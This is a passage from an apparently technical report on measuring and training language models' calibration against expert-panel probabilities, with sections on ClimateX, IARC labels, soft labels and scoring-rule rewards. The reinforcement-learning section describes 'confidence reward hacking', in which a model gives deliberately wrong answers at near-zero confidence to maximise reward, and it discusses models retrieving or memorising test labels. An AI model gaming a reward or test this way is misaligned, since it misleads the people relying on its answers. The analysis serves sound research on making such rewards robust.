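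| A measurable quantity much like the seed questions, and a user who needs a narrow range | Optimised performance weights, if they stay stable when the analyst removes a few questions |

Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts might choose equal weights when performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. Organisers should commit to such a rule before they see the experts' answers to the contested question. Otherwise they could try several sets of weights and keep the one whose result they like.

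Once the panel has finished, calculating the target with both equal and performance-based weights takes little extra work. In the ten-expert example, equal weighting gives 0.48. If the three dissenters did better on the seed questions and each got twice the weight of the others, the pooled probability would be 0.42. If a model gives the claim a probability of 0.8, its answer is far from both figures, and the evaluator can question it without deciding which weighting is right. An answer of 0.44 falls between the two figures, so the evaluator has no good reason to call the model miscalibrated.

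## Testing a model against expert-derived targets

An evaluator who has a panel's answer to a contested question can ask an AI model the same question and measure the gap between the two answers. The model should get the question in the exact wording the experts saw, along with the evidence summary they read.

### Getting a probability from the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability, but the probabilities models state often depend little on the question. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored texts and stated a confidence with each score. About 30% of the confidences were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. The confidences were almost unrelated to how far a model's score was from the consensus of the seven. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) tested a model on patients' data. The model's average confidence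 was 0.856 without worked examples in the prompt and 0.937 with them, and was no higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones.

A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to almost every claim will seem to match any panel whose pooled probability is near 0.8, so a fair test needs claims that the experts consider unlikely as well as likely. The evaluator can also ask the model about each claim and its negation, since the two probabilities should add up to 1.

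A model's confidences in the possible answers to a question often add up to more than 100%, even when only one answer can be right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidences in the four options of multiple-choice questions. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented the answer as the user's. An evaluator can divide each confidence by the total, so that 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. But this halves the confidences the model gave, and for the first option that is a bigger change than most of the differences an evaluator would want to detect. It is better to ask for the model's confidence in every option in one reply and require the total to be 100%.

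A second method is to ask the same question many times and count how many answers agree. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had a Qwen model answer factual questions 16 times each and used the share of equivalent answers as its confidence. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.825, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated probabilities scored 0.559, and a method based on the probability the model gave to the word "true" scored 0.596.

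Matta and colleagues point out that repeated sampling only works if a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty, which is doubtful for contested questions. A person with a credence of 0.6 who has to answer yes or no would say yes every time, because yes is the best single answer. If a model did the same, sampling would assign yes a probability of 1. The results are also noisy. With 16 samples, a share near one half has a standard error of 0.125, and in Matta and colleagues' study, paraphrasing a question changed the sampled confidence by 0.163 on average.

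The third method turns a model's prose into a number, which matters because most users see only the prose. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), several models rate how confident an answer sounds, guided by phrases that people have already rated. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) instead compare models' written reasoning with five reference statements, ranging from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and convert the similarities into probabilities. The conversion depends on a constant they choose. At their value of 0.01, a reference statement whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the probability, but at 0.02 it would get 2.7 times. They report that moderate changes to the constant don't affect their main findings, but the numbers are not credences.

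Models also have trouble going from numbers to words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose a phrase such as "very likely" for each. The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same prediction again, but their phrases didn't reliably get stronger as the probabilities rose. They did even worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. A model could therefore match a panel's number but still mislead users in prose, so evaluators should test the two separately. For the number, the best starting point seems to be the model's stated probability, averaged over several careful paraphrases of the question, because it at least answers the same question the experts did.

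### Choosing a distance

For a yes-or-no claim, the simplest distance between the model's probability p and the target t is the squared difference, (p − t)². If the target is the correct probability, this is exactly how much worse the model's expected Brier score is than the best possible one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does the same job for a logarithmic score:

KL = t × ln(t / p) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t) / (1 − p))

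The two distances differ most near 0 and 1. Suppose a panel gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.05, one model gives it 0.001 and another gives it 0.099. Both models are 0.049 from the target, so their squared differences are equal, but the KL divergence is 0.148 for the first and 0.016 for the second. Penalizing the first model more is sensible if people will use the answer to decide on precautions, because its probability is 50 times lower than the panel's, while the second model's is only about double. However, a single answer of exactly 0 or 1 makes the average KL divergence infinite, so the squared difference is safer for comparing models over many ordinary claims.

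For a quantity, evaluators can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(x) is the probability that the model gives to values up to x, and y is the true value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A contested question has no known y, so the evaluator replaces that term with the panel's own cumulative distribution G:

distance = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

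A model can be tested by how much worse its expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) would be than the panel's if the panel's distribution were correct. This measure doesn't depend much on the far tails, so it suits panels whose experts gave only three percentiles.

Suppose half a panel is certain the additive carboxymethylcellulose causes 1 extra case of gut inflammation per 1,000 people, and the other half is certain it causes 11.

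| Model's answer | Distance from the panel |
|---|---|
| 1 or 11, with equal probability | 0 |
| Anything from 1 to 11, spread evenly | 0.83 |
| Certainly 11 | 2.5 |
| Certainly 6 | 2.5 |

A model that is certain of 6, which no expert believes, scores no worse than one that agrees completely with half the panel. The evenly spread answer scores fairly well, even though it gives 40% probability to values between 4 and 8, which every expert rules out. So when a panel splits into camps, the evaluator should also compare the model's probabilities for a few ranges with the panel's.

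The width of the target depends on whether the evaluator compares the model with the linear pool of experts' forecasts or with individual experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports experts' forecasts of AI progress, roughly half of the total variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between experts. If variation here means variance, a typical expert's distribution has about 71% of the pool's standard deviation. A model exactly as uncertain as a typical expert would then look overconfident compared with the pool.

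### Allowing for error in the target

A panel is a small sample of the people the organisers could have asked. If ten experts' credences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of their mean is

0.25 / √10 ≈ 0.08

The panel's pooled probability is 0.48, and the 95% interval for the mean of the whole field runs from about 0.30 to 0.66. If model A gives 0.50 and model B gives 0.56, A is closer to the panel, but there is about a one in four chance that the field's mean is above 0.53, which would make B closer to the field. A single question therefore can't show which model is better. If each model's probability is estimated from 16 samples, the standard error of the gap between that estimate and the target grows to about 0.15.

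Averaging over many questions helps because, on average, the squared gap to a panel's mean equals the squared gap to the field's mean plus the squared standard error (0.006 here). A model that matched the field perfectly would therefore seem to be off by about 0.08 on a typical question. An evaluator can subtract the 0.006, or ignore it when comparing two models on the same panels, since it cancels out.

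Suppose A and B are as far from the field's mean on every question as they are from 0.48 here. B's squared gap is then 0.006 larger than A's on average. The choice of experts alone gives this difference a standard error of 0.0095 on one question, but only about 0.001 on 100 questions, each with its own panel. If the same ten experts answer all the questions, they may err in the same direction across questions, so their errors would average out less. To see how much the choice of experts affects the ranking of the models, the evaluator can repeatedly draw ten experts at random from the panel, with repeats allowed, recalculate all the targets and count how often the ranking changes.

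The spread among experts is another useful yardstick. When the panel's standard deviation is 0.25, an expert is typically about 0.26 from the mean of the other nine. A model that is 0.1 from the pool is closer to the panel than a typical member is, so it would be odd to call it badly calibrated.

All these calculations cover only the luck of who was on the panel, not mistakes that the whole field shares.

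### ClimateX

Because panels are expensive, most published tests use existing assessments. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) uses 8,094 sentences from the three main volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment, each of which ends with a label in brackets such as "(medium confidence)". The researchers removed the labels and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. They set aside 300 sentences for testing and checked them by hand.

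They tested newer models in a follow-up, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*:

| Who or what chose the labels | Share matching the IPCC's |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the other 7,794 sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| A word-matching script written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
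| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

With 300 sentences, the figures near 50% have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so RoBERTa's lead over Gemini could be luck. Still, RoBERTa did about as well as one of the best models of its time, which is striking for such a small model. *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025) reports a best score of 51.33% among four GPT models on the same dataset. GPT-4 had already reached 47% in 2023 when Lacombe and colleagues included four labelled examples in its prompt. All these models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

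One weakness of the test is that the wording of a sentence partly reveals the answer. Instead of labelling all 300 sentences itself, o3 wrote a short script that assigned labels based on certain words, such as high confidence for "very likely" and medium for "suggest". The script did better than the lay people. RoBERTa may have learned similar cues from its training sentences.

Most models chose higher confidence levels than the IPCC on average, especially for sentences labeled low or medium. The scale partly explains this pattern. "Low" is the lowest option, so any mistake about a low-confidence sentence is an overestimate, and even random guesses would look overconfident on those sentences. The average over all sentences is more informative. With the four levels numbered from 0 to 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.07 levels too high without search, and one of Meta's Llama models was 0.44 too high.

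Lacombe and colleagues also varied how many tokens (words or parts of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before answering. It matched 41.7% of the labels with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% with 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. By their measure, its overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with 384 tokens. They conclude that longer reasoning harms calibration. The rise in overconfidence is fairly convincing because they found the same pattern in a second dataset, but they varied the budget of only one model, and its accuracy recovered at the longest budget.

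### Did search find the evidence or the label?

Lacombe and colleagues credit better access to evidence for the jump to 89.3%. A simpler explanation is that the search found the IPCC's reports, which are free online and print the label right after the sentence. The researchers describe no step to keep those reports out of the search results.

*Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) suggests how much the evidence alone would help. The study used 612 conclusions from the same assessment, each paired with the passage of evidence that IPCC authors had written to support it. There were three possible labels, and always guessing "high" would be right about 55% of the time. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, matched 66% and 65% of the labels when they saw the evidence, and 57% and 58% when they saw only the conclusion and its place in the report. GPT-4o,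 which doesn't reason at length before answering, matched 41% without the evidence and 58% with it.

Even with the experts' own summary of the evidence, the best model was wrong about a third of the time on an easier, three-way choice. Gemini, using web search, scored 89% on a four-way choice, which is hard to explain if it found only evidence. It probably found many of the labels themselves, though this comparison isn't proof because the models and sentences differed.

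That helps a user who asks about climate science, because a published assessment by hundreds of experts is usually better than a model's own guess. But it is little evidence of how the model would do on a contested question that nobody has assessed. Models without search may also have memorised the labels. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3.5's answers tracked the IPCC's labels about twice as closely for the volume published before its training data ended as for the two published afterwards, although the volumes also covered different topics. A fair test would block access to the source documents and use assessments published after the model's training data ended. Results from a newly convened panel would meet both conditions as long as the organisers kept them private.

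### What the IPCC's labels measure

A model might earn a perfect score on ClimateX without search and still state poor probabilities. An IPCC confidence level grades the evidence and the experts' agreement, not the probability that a claim is true. "Heavier rain is likely (high confidence)" and "Heavier rain is unlikely (high confidence)" would have the same label, though they describe opposite chances. An evaluator who converted "high confidence" into 0.8 would be inventing a target. Scientists also don't read the IPCC's terms consistently, and the label hides any disagreement among its authors.

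ClimateX tests whether a model can identify how firmly established the IPCC considers a finding. This ability is useful, particularly for a model that summarises research, but evaluators should not present the result as a test of the model's credences.

### The cancer agency's list

Lacombe and colleagues built their second dataset from the classifications of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which has assessed 1,053 chemicals and other exposures since 1971. The agency classifies each as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B), not classifiable (3) or probably not carcinogenic (4). Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right group for 66.9% of the exposures without reasoning and 62.4% when it started to reason. Its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% as its reasoning budget grew to 320 tokens.

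IARC's groups grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco smoke. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recount that the announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because the public didn't learn the difference between strength of evidence and size of risk. A model could put processed meat in the right group and still tell a user that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes.

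Group 3 is also a problem because "not classifiable" means that the evidence is too weak to judge, so it isn't really a step between "possibly" and "probably not". Experts might give one chemical in Group 3 a 0.02 probability of being carcinogenic and another 0.4. If a model calls the second chemical possibly carcinogenic, it has the wrong group but may have a reasonable credence.

An evaluator who wants probabilities should ask how likely each exposure is to cause any cancer in people at realistic doses, and how many extra cases per 1,000 people a stated dose would cause. IARC's groups offer some guidance on the first question but none on the second, so the second needs its own data or panel.

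### Expert surveys as targets

Unlike most assessments, surveys show how individual experts' views differ. Gürdal and Torul used the IGM Economic Experts Panel, which asks leading economists how strongly they agree with statements about economics and policy. They compared 15 models' answers with the economists' 45,983 answers to 885 statements, and counted a match when a model chose the economists' most common answer. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched 64.6% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, matched 45.2% of the time.

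The models seemed too cautious on one measure and too confident on another. They chose "strongly agree" 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists. But when they rated their confidence from 1 to 10, the models averaged 7.47 and the economists 5.78.

The models matched the economists less often on statements the economists disagreed about. Much of this drop is unavoidable, though Gürdal and Torul treat it as a failure on contested questions. If only 40% of economists choose the most common answer, a randomly chosen economist matches it 40% of the time. Comparing the model with the whole distribution of answers avoids this majority-vote problem. Many of the statements are about policy and involve values, so the distribution is a better target for reporting economists' opinions than for estimating what is true.

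Other researchers have asked models to imitate the people surveyed. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares a model's optimism scores with those of chief financial officers over 93 quarters. The averages were 58.6 and 60.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, but averages can be that close even if the model misses most of the differences between executives. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025) gave models the characteristics of real economic forecasters and the data available at the time. The models' forecasts were similar to the humans' but often more accurate. An evaluator who didn't know the outcomes would have counted every difference from the humans' forecasts against the models, including those that made the models more accurate.

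A target taken from an expert survey can easily fail to match the question the model was asked. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models for the probability of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across many tasks, by 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. They describe this result as close to the 10% from a survey of AI researchers, but that figure was for 2027. The researchers' probability for 2030 must be at least 10% and was probably well above it, so the two results may look similar only because the dates differ.

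An expert forecast given as a percentage may not be the probability of the event. Members of the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate would also have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. A model trained or tested on the original wording would therefore have had the wrong target.

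### Counting hedges

These targets have faults, but they all come from experts. The hedging audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* instead expects hedging on at least 67% of contested topics, and its result depends heavily on that figure. Suppose 35 of a model's 100 answers contain no hedge. Chance could easily explain the small excess over the audit's limit of 33%, so the audit would find no evidence of overconfidence. If the designers had expected hedging 80% of the time, a model that met that target would give 35 or more unhedged answers less than once in 1,000 tries, so this model would fail.

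Hedging words are also a weak sign of a model's uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) checked models' responses to questions with known answers and found hedges in 24.7% of the wrong responses and 11.1% of the right ones. Hedging scored 0.56 at separating right responses from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Vague questions make hedges even harder to interpret. In the same study, some prompts left out information needed to answer them. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these prompts stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The audit's sample question about seed oils is similarly vague, so a hedge in the answer could reflect uncertainty about the science or about what the question means.

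An audit based on elicited targets would need precise claims and a panel's probability for each. Suppose panels assess 20 claims, giving 12 open ones probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and treating the other eight as nearly settled. A model that hedges on only the 12 open claims would have a hedging rate of 60% and fail the 67% standard, even though its hedges match the panels' doubts. Another model could hedge on all eight nearly settled claims and six of the open ones, reach 70% and pass. Scoring the models by squared distance from the panels' probabilities would rank the first above the second, provided that their stated probabilities follow the same pattern as their hedges.

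## Training a model toward expert-derived targets

The squared distance between a model's probability and a panel's can also serve as a training loss. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that distance over many questions. The model will learn to state whatever number the developer supplies, so the developer has to be sure that the number means what users will take it to mean.

### Why a soft label works

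Soft labels work for the same reason that the Brier score is proper. If a claim has a probability q of being true and a model states p, the expected Brier loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. If q is 0.3, the losses are:

| Stated probability p | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
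| 1 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Training moves the model's probability p against the slope of the loss, which is 2(p − q). If the target q is 0.3, the slope at p = 0.5 is 0.4, so training pushes p down. The slope is zero at p = 0.3.

If 30% of yes-or-no labels are "yes", they train the model toward the same probability as a soft label of 0.3, but with more noise. When the model's probability p is 0.3, the loss has a slope of −1.4 for each "yes" and 0.6 for each "no". These slopes cancel on average, but each label still pushes the model away from 0.3, while a soft label of 0.3 doesn't move it.

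None of this requires q to be correct. In the ten-expert example, training on the experts' yes-or-no votes sets q to 0.7, so the model learns the opinion share. Training on their credences gives an average squared distance of

0.7(p − 0.6)² + 0.3(p − 0.2)² = (p − 0.48)² + 0.0336

and the model learns the pooled probability, 0.48. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when data contain genuine uncertainty, the distribution of annotators' answers is the correct target and not an approximation to one. That holds for the meaning of a sentence but not for a contested fact.

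The loss function also determines how training pools the credences. Squared loss and the usual logarithmic loss both give the linear pool. Minimising the absolute gap gives the median, 0.6. Minimising the average reverse KL divergence, with the model's distribution first, gives the logarithmic pool, 0.47. A developer who picks a loss for technical convenience may change the pooling rule without noticing. Pooling the experts' credences first and training on the result avoids this.

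### Fine-tuning on soft labels

A classifier with a numerical output can learn a soft label directly. A chatbot produces text, so the developer has to decide where in the text the probability should appear.

One option is to train the model to produce each answer with the probability experts assign to it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) arranges the possible answers in a tree of tokens and trains the model to match the target probability at every branch. Suppose a panel gives "drought in Anatolia" 0.3 and "drought in Syria" 0.1 as the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse. The model should then give "drought" a probability of 0.4 and, after "drought in", give "Anatolia" 0.75 and "Syria" 0.25. A user who asks once will still see only one answer, with no sign of doubt.

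The other option is to train the model to write "48%". Ordinary fine-tuning does this crudely because it rewards the exact tokens and doesn't inherently treat 47% as a smaller mistake than 98%. A model that writes the right number may still sample its answers in different proportions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to close this gap. In one test, the prompt listed every possible output with its probability, and training removed 47% of the excess distance between the listed and sampled distributions. The best method that changed only how the model sampled removed 14%. For advice on contested questions, the written number matters more than the sampling proportions.

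Soft labels need good data. Khurana and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 41,832 social media posts, each with one to five votes on whether it was hateful or offensive. Soft labels improved calibration only slightly over majority labels, and the model's confidence on disputed posts was generally not much lower. The method of converting votes to labels also matters, since their formula turns a three-to-two vote into 0.73 rather than the majority's share, 0.6.

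Another model's uncertainty is cheaper to collect than human uncertainty but seems to be a poor substitute for it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared the two on images of digits and found that models fitted machine-made soft labels easily but struggled to learn human uncertainty. Soft labels may also work just by making a model less sure of everything, which label smoothing does without a panel by replacing every 1 with, say, 0.9. Anyone who pays for a panel should therefore compare its soft labels with label smoothing, a comparison that *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) says earlier studies left out.

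### Distilling confidence in social science

In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) used soft labels to correct a model's confidence. They first audited eight language models on 14 constructs, such as the politeness of a text or how strongly a central bank's statement favours higher interest rates. The models scored each text from 0 to 100 and stated how likely the score was to fall within a set distance of the human score. These stated probabilities were badly miscalibrated throughout.

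The repair used GPT-5-nano's answers to train BERT, a much smaller and older model. If GPT-5-nano put a text in one of ten classes with 70% confidence, that class got a soft label of 0.7 and the other nine shared the remaining 0.3. Across the nine datasets with published results, the average ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248.

That is a big improvement on a very poor start, but the distilled model's Brier score was still barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by stating 50% every time. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, did much better on the same nine datasets, with an ECE of 0.023 and a Brier score of 0.161. Wang and colleagues object that it moves nearly all the confidences toward the average accuracy, but its Brier score was better even so. Platt scaling needs human labels, which aren't available for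 contested questions. Distillation can work without them, but its soft labels in this study came from GPT-5-nano rather than experts, so the study gives little evidence of how well a model would learn a panel's judgement.

### Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a formula scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Developers of reasoning models often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores the same as a well-founded answer, and training does not reward the model for expressing uncertainty.

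Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence c along with its answer and add a Brier penalty:

reward = o − (c − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability s of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = s, where it equals s − s(1 − s) = s². Since s² rises with s, the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

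The balance between the two terms is delicate. A model could also give an answer it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, which is perfectly calibrated:

| Reward | Best answer, 60% likely to be right | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | −0.07 | 0 |

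With the second and fourth rewards, the deliberately wrong answer earns the most. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and found it in experiments on practical datasets. They prove that the combined reward is safe from it only if the Brier penalty has no more weight than correctness. If the penalty has twice the weight, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08, less than a deliberate mistake.

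Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while training with the combined reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03. On six other datasets, the model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.40 before any training.

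The method also works on forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Always stating the test set's base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and the model trained on the Brier score scored 0.165. Of five proper scoring rules, the logarithmic rule gave the lowest ECE, 0.043, and a rule that concentrates on probabilities near one half gave the highest, 0.095. All five reward honesty in theory, but their results differed, so a developer should test more than one. The main comparison used a single training run per rule, so small differences may be due to chance.

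### Rewards when no answer exists

On a contested question there is no o to put in the reward. The natural replacement is the panel's pooled probability t:

reward = −(p − t)²

The reward can omit the correctness term because the question specifies the claim, so the model can't switch to an easier one. When the question asks for a quantity, the reward can be the negative of the distance between the model's cumulative distribution and the panel's. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses the version of this score for known outcomes to train models to forecast how fast code will run.

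Learning is steadier when the model is rewarded for matching the panel's target, t, rather than a single outcome. Suppose t is 0.3 and the model tries 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A reward based on the target always favors 0.3, while one based on a single outcome would favor 0.1 after a "no" and 0.6 after a "yes".

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) measured how much such noise impairs learning, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random draw of 0 or 100, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100. In one run the model learned nearly as well as with the real answers, but in another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model rewarded only for the format of its reply.

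Levy's main experiment is the closest published case to training on a pooled human judgement. He took the 512 questions with the most trading on Polymarket, a prediction market, and rewarded small Qwen models for matching the market price. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that a small model can learn to match a crowd's probabilities, but not that its forecasts were more accurate, because the prices were both the training target and the test.

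*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market prices will struggle to beat the market, and recommends training on outcomes as well. In one scheme it describes, if the market said 60% and the event happened, any forecast between 60% and 75% counts as right. Results from finance suggest that combining the two can work. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast company mergers, using both market-implied probabilities and analyses written after the outcome. On 404 later deals, with completed and failed deals weighted equally, its Brier score was 0.151, compared with 0.199 for recalibrated market probabilities. Questions that never resolve have no outcomes to train on, so a model trained toward a panel's answers to them has no second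 signal to correct the panel's mistakes.

### Training whole passages

Users usually read a paragraph, not a number. In 2024, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed judging a passage by its effect on a reader. A model is linguistically calibrated if people who read its text go on to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages:

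1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merged them into one summary with a confidence for each claim, based on how often the claim appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries.
2. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a separate model acted as the reader, extracting the possible answers to a question and giving each a probability. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

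Human readers made better calibrated forecasts from the resulting passages than from passages from a model trained only to be factual, and were at least as accurate. The training used only trivia questions, but in tests with simulated readers the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies.

For a contested question, the reward could compare a simulated reader's forecast with the expert panel's. Suppose a passage on the additive carboxymethylcellulose says that the evidence is mixed but leans toward harm, and the reader concludes that the probability of harm is 0.7. If the panel's forecast is 0.48, the penalty is 0.22², or about 0.05. The developer could also ask the reader how far apart the experts are, and reward passages that convey the spread. The model may learn phrases that the simulated reader interprets correctly but people don't, so tests with human readers are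 essential.

### Calibration without Ground Truth

A developer may be able to improve a model's calibration without knowing the correct answers or retraining the model. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strong but miscalibrated model and a weaker reference that is calibrated. If the two sets of probabilities can't both be calibrated, the strong model must be wrong somewhere, and the method makes the smallest change to its probabilities that removes the contradiction.

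In their example, the strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half. Its average is 40%, but the reference always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the investment doubles in half of all cases, so the strong model's average is too low. If change is measured with the Brier score, the smallest correction to that average raises the model's two answers to 20% and 80%. This lowers its Brier score by exactly 0.01, regardless of how the successes are split between the two groups.

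Kong and colleagues tested the method on three families of 8-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The reference for each model was its base version, before it was trained as an assistant. Base versions tend to be less capable but better calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the assistant versions fell by over 40%.

A panel could serve as the reference if it and the model had both answered a large set of questions. But the guarantee depends on the panel's calibration, which nobody can observe on contested questions. In the investment example, the correction helps only if the true average is above 45%. If it is 40%, the correction worsens the Brier score by 0.01. Good results on seed questions would make it more credible that the panel is well calibrated.

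### Forecasting biological results

The largest experiment on training models to judge scientific claims uses laboratory results in place of expert opinion. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, EDB-Bio, from 96,000 hypotheses about how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, the model is given up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that an unseen direct test supports it. A fixed rule determines what counts as support. For example, if the hypothesis is that a drug activates a gene, the increase in the gene's activity must exceed a set size and be statistically significant.

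Exactly half the hypotheses in each field are supported, so always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which newer models have since overtaken, ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. A version with a numerical output had the best Brier score, 0.177, and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time. Versions that wrote their probability as text and were trained with a Brier reward were better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.032 compared with 0.066. Reasoning before answering didn't help the trained model.

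Part of this gain probably comes from learning that half the hypotheses are supported, which isn't true of the hypotheses scientists normally propose. Telling the untrained models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly, so the base rate doesn't explain the whole gain. The experiment shows that a model can learn to weigh mixed evidence when direct tests supply the answers. It is still unknown whether this skill would help on a claim that nobody can test directly.

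### How the training can fail

A model can have any of the failures below while its answers stay close to the panel's targets. Testing it on questions that resolve later can reveal the failure, provided that the developer keeps those questions out of training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that questions that have already resolved may be in a model's original training data, so the test questions should resolve after that data ends.

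A model that can't tell claims apart minimises its squared loss by always giving the average target. This is hard to see on contested questions because their targets cluster in the middle. If the targets all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a model that always outputs 0.5 is never more than 0.1 from the target. A low expected calibration error doesn't rule this out, as Band and colleagues note. On held-out questions, the developer should compare the model's Brier score with the score from always predicting the base rate, and check that the model gives higher probabilities to the claims that turn out true.

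A model may learn surface cues of controversy, giving probabilities near 0.5 when a question contains words like "debate" or "seed oils". The small classifier fine-tuned on ClimateX may have learned the IPCC's phrasing in a similar way. A model that does this will hedge on settled claims that sound controversial and miss real disputes described in dull language. One check is to ask pairs of questions that differ only in a number, such as whether a forthcoming trial will find more than 5 or more than 50 extra cases per 1,000. The model should give the second question a much lower probability. Another check is to train a simple word-counting program on the same targets. If it predicts the outcomes as well as the model does, the model has probably learned little more than which words go with which targets.

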